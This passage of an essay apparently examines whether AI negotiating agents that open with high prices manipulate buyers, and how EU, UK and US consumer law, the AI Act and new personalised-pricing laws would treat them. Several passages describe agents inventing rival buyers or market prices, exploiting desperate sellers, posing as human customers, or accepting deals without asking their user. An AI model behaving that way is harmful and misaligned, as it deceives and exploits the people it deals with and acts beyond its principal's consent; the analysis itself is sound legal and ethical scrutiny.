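However, it doesn't justify what happens to people who bargain alone, who are likely to know the least about haggling. AI buyers can be anchored too, and people in Anthropic's staff market did not notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices, so people with agents may feel more protected than they are. Small sellers would also bear much of the burden of the contest, like the Chinese shop whose staff struggled to keep up with Qwen.

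### What moves an offer across the line

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation is often less important than identifying which feature of an influence prompts the accusation and asking whether that feature is a problem. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, thinks manipulation has no sharp boundary, and that an influence is a clearer case the more of the typical features it has. Both ideas apply to the bicycle offer, which is close to ordinary haggling but becomes harder to defend with each of the following changes.

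The agent could also lie, for example by inventing another buyer who is coming at six with 1,050. The main argument for the offer was that it misstated nothing, and a lie removes that argument. One can object to the lie without any theory of anchoring. People in Mell and colleagues' studies also became much more reluctant once lying was involved. Someone buying one bicycle has not agreed to rules that allow such lies, even if, as a defender of Carr could say, seasoned traders expect them from one another.

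Concealment is harder to judge because all bargaining involves some. The agent can fairly keep the owner's limit of 700 to itself, as the buyer does with her 1,000. Hiding the fact that its price is negotiable, or presenting itself as an impartial adviser, is different because the buyer then doesn't know that she needs to protect herself. A brief notice such as "prices may vary" may not be enough, because it doesn't explain who is trying to influence her, by what strategy or why. Susser and colleagues argue that people can resist manipulation only if they know all three.

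Personal targeting matters most when the agent chooses its figure by how easily the person is swayed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists targeting, hiddenness and the exploitation of weaknesses as marks of manipulation, but doesn't require all three. An agent could target someone without having a profile of them. If a seller mentions in the chat that the rent is due on Friday, an agent buying for a dealer can immediately lower its opening offer. Human dealers do this too, and many people think badly of them for it.

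That seller is also vulnerable, which makes the same offer worse even if the agent ignores the remark about the rent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that less sophisticated people are easier to trick and desperate ones easier to pressure. The pensioner selling a car may be both. Another dealer would just ignore an opening offer of $2,000 for a car worth $5,000, but it could cost the pensioner most of the car's value. Even without knowing every customer's circumstances, a firm can know that it is buying from private sellers and that some of them will believe the first figure they hear.

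The last change is to remove the buyer's way out. The 1,200 is tolerable largely because she can close the app and buy the other bicycle. The jam maker that depends on one supermarket chain has no such choice, and neither does someone whose car has broken down beside the only garage for miles. Shen and colleagues add that manipulation is more serious when the person cannot undo what they did. A buyer who can return the bicycle within a week can still walk away after the number's effect has had time to wear off.

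## The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Consumer law in the EU and the UK mostly covers businesses that deal with consumers, so it would not apply to the bicycle sale described so far, which is between two private individuals. Suppose instead that a shop is selling the bicycle and would accept 700 euros. Its agent opens at 1,200 in a chat window with an ordinary consumer who has seen a similar bicycle elsewhere for 1,000.

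The main EU law on such a sale is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* of 2005, which every member country has made part of its national law. It bans misleading practices, aggressive practices and, under a general clause, other practices that fall short of *professional diligence*, the skill and care that an honest trader owes its customers. It does not limit what a shop may charge.

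### An honest opening of 1,200

A practice misleads if it gives false information or is otherwise likely to deceive people, for example by presenting a true price deceptively. The 1,200 is not false, since the shop would gladly sell at that price. But if the agent displayed it like a fixed price tag and then sold the same model for 850 to anyone who haggled, a regulator could argue that it had deceived the people who paid in full. That argument might fail, because the Directive requires a shop to state its price but does not expressly require it to say that the price is negotiable. The shop does not have to disclose its limit of 700.

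A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs someone's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or *undue influence*. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a 2019 case about the phone company Orange Polska, whose customers had to sign their contracts while a courier waited. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier added pressure, for example by warning that any delay would mean worse terms. A price in a chat window puts less pressure on a buyer than a courier at the door, but sending thirty messages in an evening could be aggressive, because courts must consider persistence.

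Under the remaining provision, the general clause, a dealer in used bicycles can argue that honest traders have always started with a high price and then lowered it. That argument would be harder for a phone company whose customers expect fixed prices, or for a firm that had tested several opening offers and kept the one that most distorted its customers' judgment.

Under each of these rules, a regulator also has to show that the practice is likely to make the *average consumer*, a notional buyer who is reasonably well-informed and observant, take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The decision can concern the terms of a purchase as well as whether to buy, so an opening offer that led the buyer to pay 920 instead of 850 would count even if she would have bought the bicycle anyway. The general clause also requires the practice to appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make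 an informed decision. Courts use their own judgment to decide how the average consumer would react, and the Directive's preamble states that the test is not statistical. A judge who thinks that any sensible adult ignores an inflated first price could therefore reject a complaint that the experimental evidence supports.

### Cognitive biases in court

In November 2024 the Court of Justice made that kind of reasoning harder to defend. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had offered customers a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. Italy's competition authority considered the practice aggressive, partly because customers might believe they had to take the insurance to get the loan. An Italian court then asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is the rational decision-maker of economic theory or someone with ordinary human biases.

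According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment in case C-646/22, the Court accepted that cognitive biases can influence the average consumer, but said that the risk of a bias does not necessarily mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour. Offering two products together was not in itself an act of pressure, even though it was likely to create a *framing bias*, in which the way a choice is presented affects what people choose.

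The same reasoning should apply to anchoring. The shop can't defend itself merely by saying that a well-informed buyer is immune to anchors. But a regulator would have to show that high opening prices appreciably impair people's decisions in sales like this one. The wheel-of-fortune experiment doesn't show that, and most of the existing evidence comes from laboratories and written scenarios.

The shop's own records might be the best evidence, if its agent had randomly chosen an opening price of 900 or 1,200 for each of thousands of customers. A court would probably still want to know how much of any difference in the prices they paid was due to anchoring, because someone who draws a sensible conclusion from an opening price can still make an informed decision.

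The Court also considered remedies. As IPPT explains, a national authority may require a cooling-off period between the two contracts once it has established that a practice is unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well. Someone who buys a bicycle online from a shop already has a similar protection, because EU law lets consumers cancel most distance purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. She can use that time to check the prices of similar bicycles, but she usually has to pay to return the one she bought. If the anchor cost her 70 euros and the return costs 50, she saves only 20 by cancelling, and she has to look for a bicycle again.

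### A false usual price

If the agent writes "usually 1,500, yours for 1,200" and the shop has never charged 1,500, the claim is much easier to challenge. It gives false information about a price advantage and is likely to affect what people pay.

The Directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they affected anyone's decision. One item bans giving a consumer materially inaccurate information about market conditions with the intention of getting them to buy on worse terms than the market normally offers. A shop that told its agent to say "these sell for 1,400 used" when they sell for 900 would probably break that rule.

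If the language model invented the 1,400, the shop could argue that it didn't intend to mislead anyone. That defence would help against the blacklist but not against the ordinary rule on misleading practices. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered the case of UPC, a cable company that had given one Hungarian customer the wrong end date for a billing period. It held that giving wrong information to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake. A shop whose agent makes up market prices is in a similar position, and its agent may be repeating the mistake in hundreds of chats.

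Under a separate EU rule, a shop that announces a price reduction on goods must state the earlier price, normally the lowest it charged in at least the previous 30 days. If it asked 1,300 for three weeks and 1,250 for the fourth, it must compare the new price with 1,250, even if it asked 1,500 last year. In a 2024 case about the supermarket chain Aldi Süd, the Court held that the shop must also calculate the advertised reduction from that lowest price.

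The rule probably does not cover a concession in a private chat, such as coming down from 1,200 to 1,050 after the buyer objects. An agent could also get round it by listing the bicycle at 1,500 for a month, without expecting to sell it at that price, and then truthfully announcing a reduction to 1,200. A regulator could still call the 1,500 misleading if the shop never meant it as a real price, but it would need evidence of the shop's intent.

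### A personalised anchor

An agent might also tell no lies but ask one buyer for 1,200 and another for 1,450 because of what it knows about them. EU consumer law generally permits this. Since May 2022, however, traders have had to tell consumers, before they agree to a distance contract, if the price was personalised through automated decision-making. The trader does not have to reveal which data it used or what it asked other people to pay.

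This duty works better for a web page with a single price than for a negotiation. The shop only has to disclose the personalisation before the buyer is bound, so the agent could open at 1,450, haggle for half an hour, agree on 1,010 and only then mention that it had personalised the price. By then the anchor would already have influenced the price. It's also debatable whether 1,010 is a personalised price at all if only the opening offer was based on the buyer's profile, though the agent would have opened lower without the profile. The duty also doesn't cover sales inside a shop, so a car dealer's agent that haggles with a customer on a showroom tablet, using data about what the customer has looked at, need not disclose anything under this rule.

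The Directive may still apply to personalisation that exploits a weakness. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission, the EU's executive, says that using data about a consumer's vulnerabilities for commercial purposes can amount to undue influence. It also suggests that when a practice is highly personalised, a court can judge its effect from the position of the one person it targeted. The shop could then no longer argue that a steadier buyer would have ignored the 1,450, because it picked that figure for a suggestible one. But the guidance isn't binding, and the regulator would have to obtain the profile.

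### A vulnerable buyer

Finally, suppose the buyer tells the agent that someone stole her old bicycle and that she will lose her job if she can't get to work on Monday. The agent then stops making concessions.

When a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group of vulnerable people, and the trader could have foreseen this, a court judges it by its effect on an average member of that group. But the Directive mentions only infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. This buyer is young, healthy and sceptical, and is vulnerable because she needs a bicycle by Monday.

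The rules on aggressive practices are more useful to her. In deciding whether a trader used undue influence, a court must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. It is hard to prove what a human salesperson knew, but the agent's chat log shows the buyer's message and when the concessions stopped. The shop might answer that no employee read the message. That seems a poor defence for a company that used the agent to read messages, but it could succeed if the court thinks only people can know something.

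The shop has a better defence on the substance, because the Directive still requires pressure and it is ordinary for a seller to refuse to lower a price. The buyer could also buy the 1,000-euro bicycle from the other shop. A finding of undue influence would be much more likely if the agent had told her that she would certainly lose her job unless she bought within ten minutes.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

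Since February 2025 the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative AI systems. The maximum fine for a company is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulative techniques, a regulator would have to establish every element in this table.

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | The same 1,200 for every buyer | An opening chosen by how easily the buyer is swayed |
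|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful where opening high is customary | Probably |
| It aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Hard to prove | Easier to prove, because the firm selected people for this weakness |
| The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Yes, if anchoring moved the price from 850 to 920 | Yes, in the same way |
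| The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be | Very unlikely at 70 euros | Very unlikely at 70 euros, possible at several thousand |

The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases or other weaknesses, which is broad enough to cover an agent built to exploit anchoring. They exclude lawful persuasion from the bans, which roughly means influence that is open about its aims and gives people accurate information to weigh. The 1,200 figure falls somewhere between manipulation and lawful persuasion, because the agent is open about wanting the money but the figure gives the buyer little information that would help her judge the bicycle. The guidelines have no specific rule for opening offers.

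The AI Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. If a shop's honest figure of 1,200 is lawful under the Directive, the shop would therefore have a strong defence against a charge under the Act.

The word "purposefully" in the first element may not protect a firm that never meant to manipulate anyone. The guidelines describe systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from feedback. An agent rewarded for profit could learn to open high in this way, as the bicycle calculation in an earlier section showed. According to the preamble, a regulator also doesn't have to prove that the firm intended to cause significant harm.

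Significant harm can be financial. The guidelines' criteria include how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is reversible. A single loss of 70 euros, which the buyer may be able to undo by returning the bicycle, is almost certainly not significant. A pensioner who sells a car worth 5,000 euros for 2,000 loses 3,000, perhaps permanently, and that might be significant.

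An agent that costs a million customers 20 euros each is a harder case. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that the total loss of 20 million euros is significant. The firm would answer that the Act was meant for serious injuries and that no member of the group has suffered one. The firm's reading seems more natural, but the text does not rule out the regulator's.

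Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator doesn't have to show any manipulative or deceptive technique, so an agent could break this rule with an honest offer. One of the guidelines' examples is an algorithm that aims ads for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are desperate for money. An agent that lowers its offer for the pensioner's car when it learns that the rent is due on Friday would be doing something similar.

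This matters to the pensioner because the Directive mainly covers sales to consumers and gives much less protection to a consumer who sells to a business. It can apply when the business's purchase is part of a sale to the consumer, as when a dealer takes an old car in part exchange for a new one, but a dealer that only buys cars may fall outside it. The AI Act has no such limit, but it does not treat being easy to anchor as a vulnerability, so a well-paid engineer of 40 who is very suggestible would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

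### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November as COM(2026) 1100, is a proposal to replace the Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member country. It would carry over the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones for digital sales. The European Parliament and the member countries' governments have not yet agreed to it.

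Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal covers shops as well as websites, despite its name. Most of the provisions that might affect a negotiating agent are in the new chapter on digital fairness. Any breach of that chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

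Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A chat window is an online interface, but it's less clear that quoting a price in it counts as designing or running it. A shop would say that Article 10 is about buttons and menus. A regulator could answer that when customers shop entirely by conversation, the agent's messages are the interface. If the regulator were right, a high opening price chosen for its effect on buyers' judgment could be unlawful even if it contained no false statement.

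The proposal would also extend the blacklist to 62 practices. Ten of these are *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, mentions creating an impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also lists repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An ambitious first offer does not match any of these. But an agent that invents a rival buyer might be creating a false impression of scarcity. One that makes another offer each time the buyer says no might be trying to make her reverse her decision, although people also haggle this way, and a buyer who rejects a price usually hopes to hear a lower one.

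The Commission could later add digital practices to the list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power but regret that it would not extend to the rest of the blacklist. If manipulative haggling by AI became common online, the Commission could ban a particular form of it, but it could not use this power to ban the same practice by a salesperson in a showroom.

Article 13 comes closest to a rule on personalised anchors. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would ban profile-based prices that could well harm a consumer if the trader is reasonably sure that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which narrows the ban.

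It could still apply to the crudest kind of personalised anchor. The proposal treats credulity as a form of vulnerability. A firm that scores each customer on how easily a high number sways them has nearly recorded that some are credulous, and would struggle to deny knowing it. A firm that makes higher opening offers to first-time buyers may reach many of the same people without keeping such a record. Like the existing disclosure duty, the Article covers prices, so a firm could argue that an opening offer falls outside it because the offer only starts a negotiation.

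The proposal would help the buyer who needs a bicycle by Monday. It defines vulnerability by disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgment. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognising that anyone can become vulnerable through personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical of the test. She points out that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can observe and infer such states. The threat of losing a job might well be grave enough to meet the definition. A nurse's tiredness after a night shift probably would not be, though it may be what makes her accept the fourth offer.

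Articles 26 and 27 cover AI agents, but mainly to protect the consumers who use them. Dolejš explains that a trader offering consumers an agent that can make contracts would have to let them choose whether to approve every contract, only some kinds, or none. A user could, for example, ask to approve anything above a maximum price. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, regards these articles as the proposal's most innovative part, with a duty of disclosure to stop agents from becoming "double agents". The approval choices would have helped Robb, the Toronto man whose agent accepted lowball offers for a keyboard without asking him, but they would not protect the person negotiating with a user's agent.

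The Commission could fine firms up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect many EU countries. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so the existing Directive would stay in place for some time even with quick agreement.

### The United Kingdom

UK law still resembles the EU Directive, from which much of it came. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025, also bans misleading and aggressive practices and breaches of professional diligence. As in the EU, most of these bans apply only if the practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. UK courts may consider the Compass Banca judgment but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU.

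An honest opening price of 1,200 is therefore probably lawful in the UK, but a false claim about the usual price is not. The 2024 Act contains neither the EU's 30-day rule for price reductions nor its duty to disclose personalised prices, both of which took effect after the UK left. A regulator objecting to a personalised anchor would have to rely on the general rules, for instance by arguing that the shop had left out information the buyer needed.

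UK law protects vulnerable people more broadly than EU law does. A person can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, which need not be grave, as well as their age, health or credulity. UK law also covers traders who buy from consumers, so it protects a pensioner selling a car to a dealer's agent, which the EU Directive may not do.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine firms up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover under the Act without first going to court, and a firm may also have to compensate its customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that firms are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A British dealer whose chatbot made an offer like the one from BMW Toronto's "Quinn" could not avoid responsibility by blaming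 the software, although whether the offer formed a binding contract would be a separate question.

The guidance covers marketing, refunds, customer queries and deal comparison, but not haggling. Some of its advice still applies easily to haggling, such as telling firms to test agents before release, check regularly that they comply with the law, and fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. A firm that followed this advice would read its agent's negotiations and notice if the agent had invented a rival buyer. It might also notice that high opening prices cost certain customers far more than others. It would then find it harder to say that it had taken proper care.

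The CMA also expects a firm to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. In the imagined negotiations that Shen and Jin studied, people's counteroffers stayed closer to an offer when an algorithm had made it. A shop with a haggling agent should therefore disclose that it is AI, even though disclosure might strengthen the anchor. The CMA's warning against overstating what an AI can do may be more useful than disclosure. An agent that asks everyone for 1,200 should not claim that it worked out the price from market data.

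### People outside the rules

These laws protect consumers from businesses, but consumers now have agents too. When Qwen told a shop that its user had only 350 yuan for a coat, the person reading the message worked for a trader, so EU or UK consumer law would not have protected the shop. It also does not protect a private seller from another private person's agent, as in the original bicycle sale. Someone who relied on a lie may be able to undo the contract under the ordinary law of fraud or misrepresentation, but that law does not forbid an honest lowball offer, however much the offer distorts the seller's judgment.

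The AI Act goes a little further. Consumers who use an agent for private purposes have no duties under it, but the company that supplies the agent does. Its bans on manipulation are also not limited to consumer sales. Since August 2026, suppliers have also had to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that wrote to EU shops in the style of an ordinary customer, as Qwen did to the Chinese shop selling robot vacuum cleaners, would probably break that rule. A shop assistant who knew the customer was an AI might at least realise that it can keep bargaining without effort.

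Small businesses that deal with larger ones have even less protection. The EU has a directive on unfair trading practices in the food supply chain, which would cover the jam maker if the supermarket chain is sufficiently larger. It restricts practices such as late payment and short-notice cancellation, and forbids the buyer to retaliate against a supplier that exercises its legal rights. In the UK, the largest supermarkets must follow a code on dealing fairly with their suppliers. Neither the directive nor the code limits how far below last year's price the chain's agent's opening offer can be. No equivalent EU law protects a company that makes bicycle bells for a large retailer, although several member countries have their own rules against abusing a smaller firm's economic dependence.

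## The law in the United States

In the original bicycle sale, one private person sells to another, so most American consumer law doesn't apply. The sale is still governed by contract law, which lets the owner ask for any price. Judges generally don't check whether a buyer got a good deal. If the buyer agrees to pay $920, she owes $920, even if she would have paid only $850 if the agent had never mentioned $1,200. Contract law is mostly state law, but this principle hardly varies between states.

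### Sales talk and statements of fact

The buyer may be able to undo the contract if a false statement led her to make it. The statement usually has to be one of fact, because courts expect buyers to discount opinions and sales talk. In a 1918 dispute over a vacuum-cleaner business, the federal judge Learned Hand wrote that there is some talk "which no sensible man takes seriously". The seller's general praise of its machines was talk of this kind, but its claim that it had not yet put them on the market was a statement of fact.

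On that basis, "worth every cent of 1,200" is sales talk, and "someone else is coming at six with 1,050" is a statement of fact. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a rival offer of $10,000 a year to get a higher rent. "These sell for 1,400 used" is harder to classify, because it could be a guess at the bicycle's value or a report of actual sales.

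Courts are more willing to treat an opinion as a statement of fact when the speaker seems to know far more than the listener. In 1968 a Florida court let a 51-year-old widow sue a dance studio that had flattered her into buying 2,302 hours of lessons for about $31,000. The court reasoned that the studio could judge her talent much better than she could. This exception could matter for negotiating agents, since people may assume that an algorithm knows the market. If an agent calls 1,200 "a fair price on current data", a court might find that the agent implied such data existed.

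A court can also refuse to enforce a contract that is *unconscionable*, which usually requires both an unfair bargaining process and grossly one-sided terms. In a New York case from 1969, a family on welfare had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. Paying $920 instead of $850 for a bicycle is far less one-sided. The pensioner who sells a car worth $5,000 for $2,000 has a better argument, but would probably also need to show that the bargaining process was unfair, for example because of a false claim that $2,000 was the going rate.

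### How much bluffing lawyers may do

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, on which states base their own rules for lawyers, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. Todd, writing on ethics for the D.C. Bar, observes that the rule still "permits a degree of guile". Under its second comment, estimates of price or value in a negotiation and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact.

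A lawyer selling the bicycle could therefore probably say it was worth 1,200, and might even get away with saying that the owner wouldn't take less than 1,000 when the true limit was 700. The lawyer could not invent a rival buyer. According to *Office of the General Counsel*, the convention also doesn't excuse misstating how much insurance is available or settling a case without revealing that the client has died.

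This standard is generous, but it governs professional discipline for lawyers, not what a shop may tell its customers. It also depends on what people in a negotiation ordinarily take as fact. An opposing lawyer knows to discount a claim about a client's limit, whereas a student chatting with a shop's assistant may not know the price is negotiable.

### Deception under the FTC Act

If a shop is selling the bicycle, it is subject to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Commission can enforce Section 5, but states have similar laws, most of which let customers sue.

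Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does.

The honest 1,200 probably doesn't meet the first element. "Usually 1,500, yours for 1,200" meets all three if the shop never charged 1,500. This is true even if a language model invented the figure, because the test is whether a claim is likely to mislead, not what the firm intended. Correcting the figure before the buyer pays might not help. Under the statement, a firm that uses deception to make first contact with a buyer may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. This rule suits anchoring, because a correction may not remove a number's effect.

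Calling the price an opinion gives the shop only limited protection. The FTC can act against an opinion that the speaker doesn't honestly hold, or one that misrepresents its basis, such as when an agent claims that a standard price came from market research. When a firm aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges it by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. That would make it easier to act against an agent that told only first-time buyers its price was standard.

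Section 5 can also protect sellers. In 2022 Opendoor, a company that buys homes online, agreed to pay $62 million after the FTC alleged that it had misled homeowners into thinking they would make more selling to it than on the open market. The FTC said that Opendoor's supposedly market-value offers were below market value on average. The pensioner could use a similar argument if the dealer's agent described 2,000 as the car's market value, but not if it simply offered 2,000.

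### Is anchoring an unfair practice?

A practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone. Congress added the current test for unfairness to the FTC Act in 1994, based on a 1980 FTC policy statement. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Injury is the easiest element to prove. A $70 loss is small, but under the 1980 statement a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a loss of $20 for each of a million customers should be enough. The FTC would still need evidence that anchoring caused the loss, because the statement excludes speculative harm.

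Whether a buyer could reasonably avoid the injury is a harder question. Courts consider whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and the means to avoid it. Even estate agents mostly denied that a listing price influenced them, so it seems unreasonable to expect an ordinary buyer to correct for anchoring. According to the 1980 statement, the FTC usually acts against a seller who "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free decisions, and anchoring is arguably such an obstacle.

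However, a buyer can avoid overpaying without getting rid of the bias. The bicycle buyer has already seen a similar one for $1,000, and five minutes of searching might turn up another at $850. She could also set a target price before the chat, which greatly reduced the first mover's advantage in experiments. The shop would say that the FTC expects this of consumers, who are supposed to survey the alternatives and choose among them. But the FTC accepts in its statement that some precautions cost too much to be practical, such as hiring an independent expert. A customer who needs an unusual repair, or a used camera whose condition is hard to judge, may have no cheaper way to check the price.

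The precedents only partly help the FTC. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (1985), lenders challenged a rule against certain harsh loan terms, such as one that let a lender take part of a borrower's wages without going to court. They argued that the FTC had no authority to get consumers "better bargains" unless there was deceit, coercion or the withholding of important information. The court upheld the rule, so unfairness can cover honest conduct. But the ruling helps less with anchoring, because borrowers have little reason to study what happens if they default, while most buyers look at the price first.

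The last element requires weighing benefits. Haggling can help people who would only buy for less than a fixed price, but the FTC could answer that a shop can haggle without choosing an opening price to distort the buyer's judgment. The shop has a better argument if competition forces it to spend the extra $70 on lower prices for other customers, because consumers as a group then lose nothing. The FTC also counts the cost of a remedy, and working out a permissible opening price for every kind of item would be expensive.

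An unfairness case against an honest opening price of 1,200 given to every buyer would therefore probably fail whenever buyers can easily compare prices. The case would be stronger against an agent that set each customer's opening price by how suggestible they were, especially for goods without a clear market price. However, while the 1980 statement lists undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers as an unfair practice, a footnote limits this, in advertising and promotion, to coercive-like conduct that does significant harm. A personalised opening price is far less coercive than one of the statement's examples, a company whose workers took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought its services.

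### Fictitious former prices

The FTC's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967, 16 C.F.R. Part 233) are the part of American law closest to anchoring. They explain how the FTC applies Section 5 to price comparisons, but are not themselves binding.

In the Guides' main example, a shopkeeper pays $5 each for pens and normally sells them for $7.50. He charges $10 for a few days, expecting to sell almost none, then advertises "Were $10, Now Only $7.50!" The Guides call this claim false, even though every word is literally true, because he set the $10 price only to make $7.50 look cheap. A former price is real if the shop recently offered the item at that price, openly and in good faith, for a reasonably long time, even if nobody bought it. But a shop that writes "formerly sold at" needs to have made substantial sales at that price.

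This would stop an agent from presenting its own opening offers as former prices. Suppose it opens at 1,500 in every private chat and comes down as soon as the buyer objects. It can't then tell the next buyer that the bicycle "was 1,500", because under the Guides a price that a shop cut immediately, or never offered openly, is fictitious. The Guides don't forbid opening at 1,500. Nor would they naturally apply to "I was asking 1,200, but I'll take 1,050" within one chat, where the buyer has seen the earlier figure and knows how long it lasted.

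The Guides also cover market comparisons that use real but unrepresentative prices. If a few small shops charge $15 for a pen and the main ones charge about $7.50, a seller may not advertise a "retail value" of $15. Likewise, an agent that searched a hundred listings and quoted the highest price as the usual one would mislead the buyer, even though a seller really was asking that price.

Private lawsuits under state law have tested such claims. According to a summary by the advertisers' association ANA (2024), customers of the craft chain Michaels alleged that everything on its website had been 20 per cent off the "regular" price for more than two years. Michaels replied that not all shoppers know about a discount or use it. The court refused to dismiss the case, which means that the allegations, if proved, could support a claim. A shop whose agent quoted 1,200 and lowered the price only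 for customers who objected could make Michaels' argument more convincingly, since some customers would actually pay 1,200.

### State laws on personalised prices

Since November 2025, New York has required a business that uses personal data and an algorithm to set a consumer's price to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* (Public.Law) requires this notice alongside every "offer or announcement" of such a price. An agent that opens at 1,450 because of a buyer's profile would have to show her the notice with that offer, whereas the EU duty lets it wait until just before she is bound. The shop could object that an opening offer isn't yet a price, but the word "offer" makes that objection weak.

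The law may cover haggling even when the agent has no profile of the buyer. It defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. If the buyer types "I'll give you 750" and the agent uses that to choose its next figure, it has arguably used her personal data to set her price. Legislators probably weren't thinking of haggling, but Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* advises businesses to expect a broad reading. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, but the state's attorney general must first send a warning letter and give the firm time to fix the problem.

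New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by passing the One Fair Price Act. The act would replace this disclosure duty with a ban, with maximum penalties of $5,000 for a first violation and at least $20,000 for each later one, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All* says that the act would cover setting or adjusting a "reference price or consumer price", which seems broad enough to include a personalised opening offer. Genuine discounts would remain legal, so parties could dispute whether a private concession counts as one.

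The Act would also require firms to disclose the use of algorithms that change prices for other reasons, including how often prices change and under what conditions. If this duty covered haggling, an agent that lowered its price by $50 after every refusal would have to tell buyers that refusing lowers the price, which would be more useful than most notices. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill, which was still unsigned in mid-November, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026).

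Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey have also passed laws this year, and FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) compares them. The table shows how these laws and New York's might apply to a shop's agent that uses personal data while haggling over a bicycle.

| Law | Status | Would it cover the haggling? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's disclosure law | In force | Probably, from the first offer |
| New York's One Fair Price Act | Awaiting the governor's decision | Probably, as a ban |
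| New York City's ban | Council approved it on 12 November 2026 | Probably |
| Connecticut's ban for retailers | Starts in February 2027 | Probably, unless the shop publicly posts its discounts and their terms |
| Maryland's ban | In force since October 2026 | No, it covers food |
| New Jersey's ban | Starts in August 2027 | No, it covers groceries and household supplies |

Connecticut's exception is poorly suited to haggling, because a shop that posted its concessions in advance would have little left to haggle over. None of these laws covers an agent that makes the same ambitious offer to everyone and uses no personal data, except perhaps the One Fair Price Act, through its disclosure duty. New York's disclosure law protects only people who buy, lease or receive something, so it would not help the pensioner selling a car.

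### Laws on disclosing a bot

Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or purchase. The law applies to individuals as well as firms, so a shopper's agent that poses as a human customer could break it. But someone would have to prove an intent to deceive, and an agent that makes an honest offer without mentioning that it is AI may be within the law.

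Under a 2025 Maine law, a business may not use a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly tells them otherwise. In Utah, a business generally has to disclose the AI only if the consumer clearly asks. Stricter rules apply to sensitive dealings in licensed occupations. These laws apply whether or not the conversation includes haggling, but none requires the agent to reveal that its price is negotiable.

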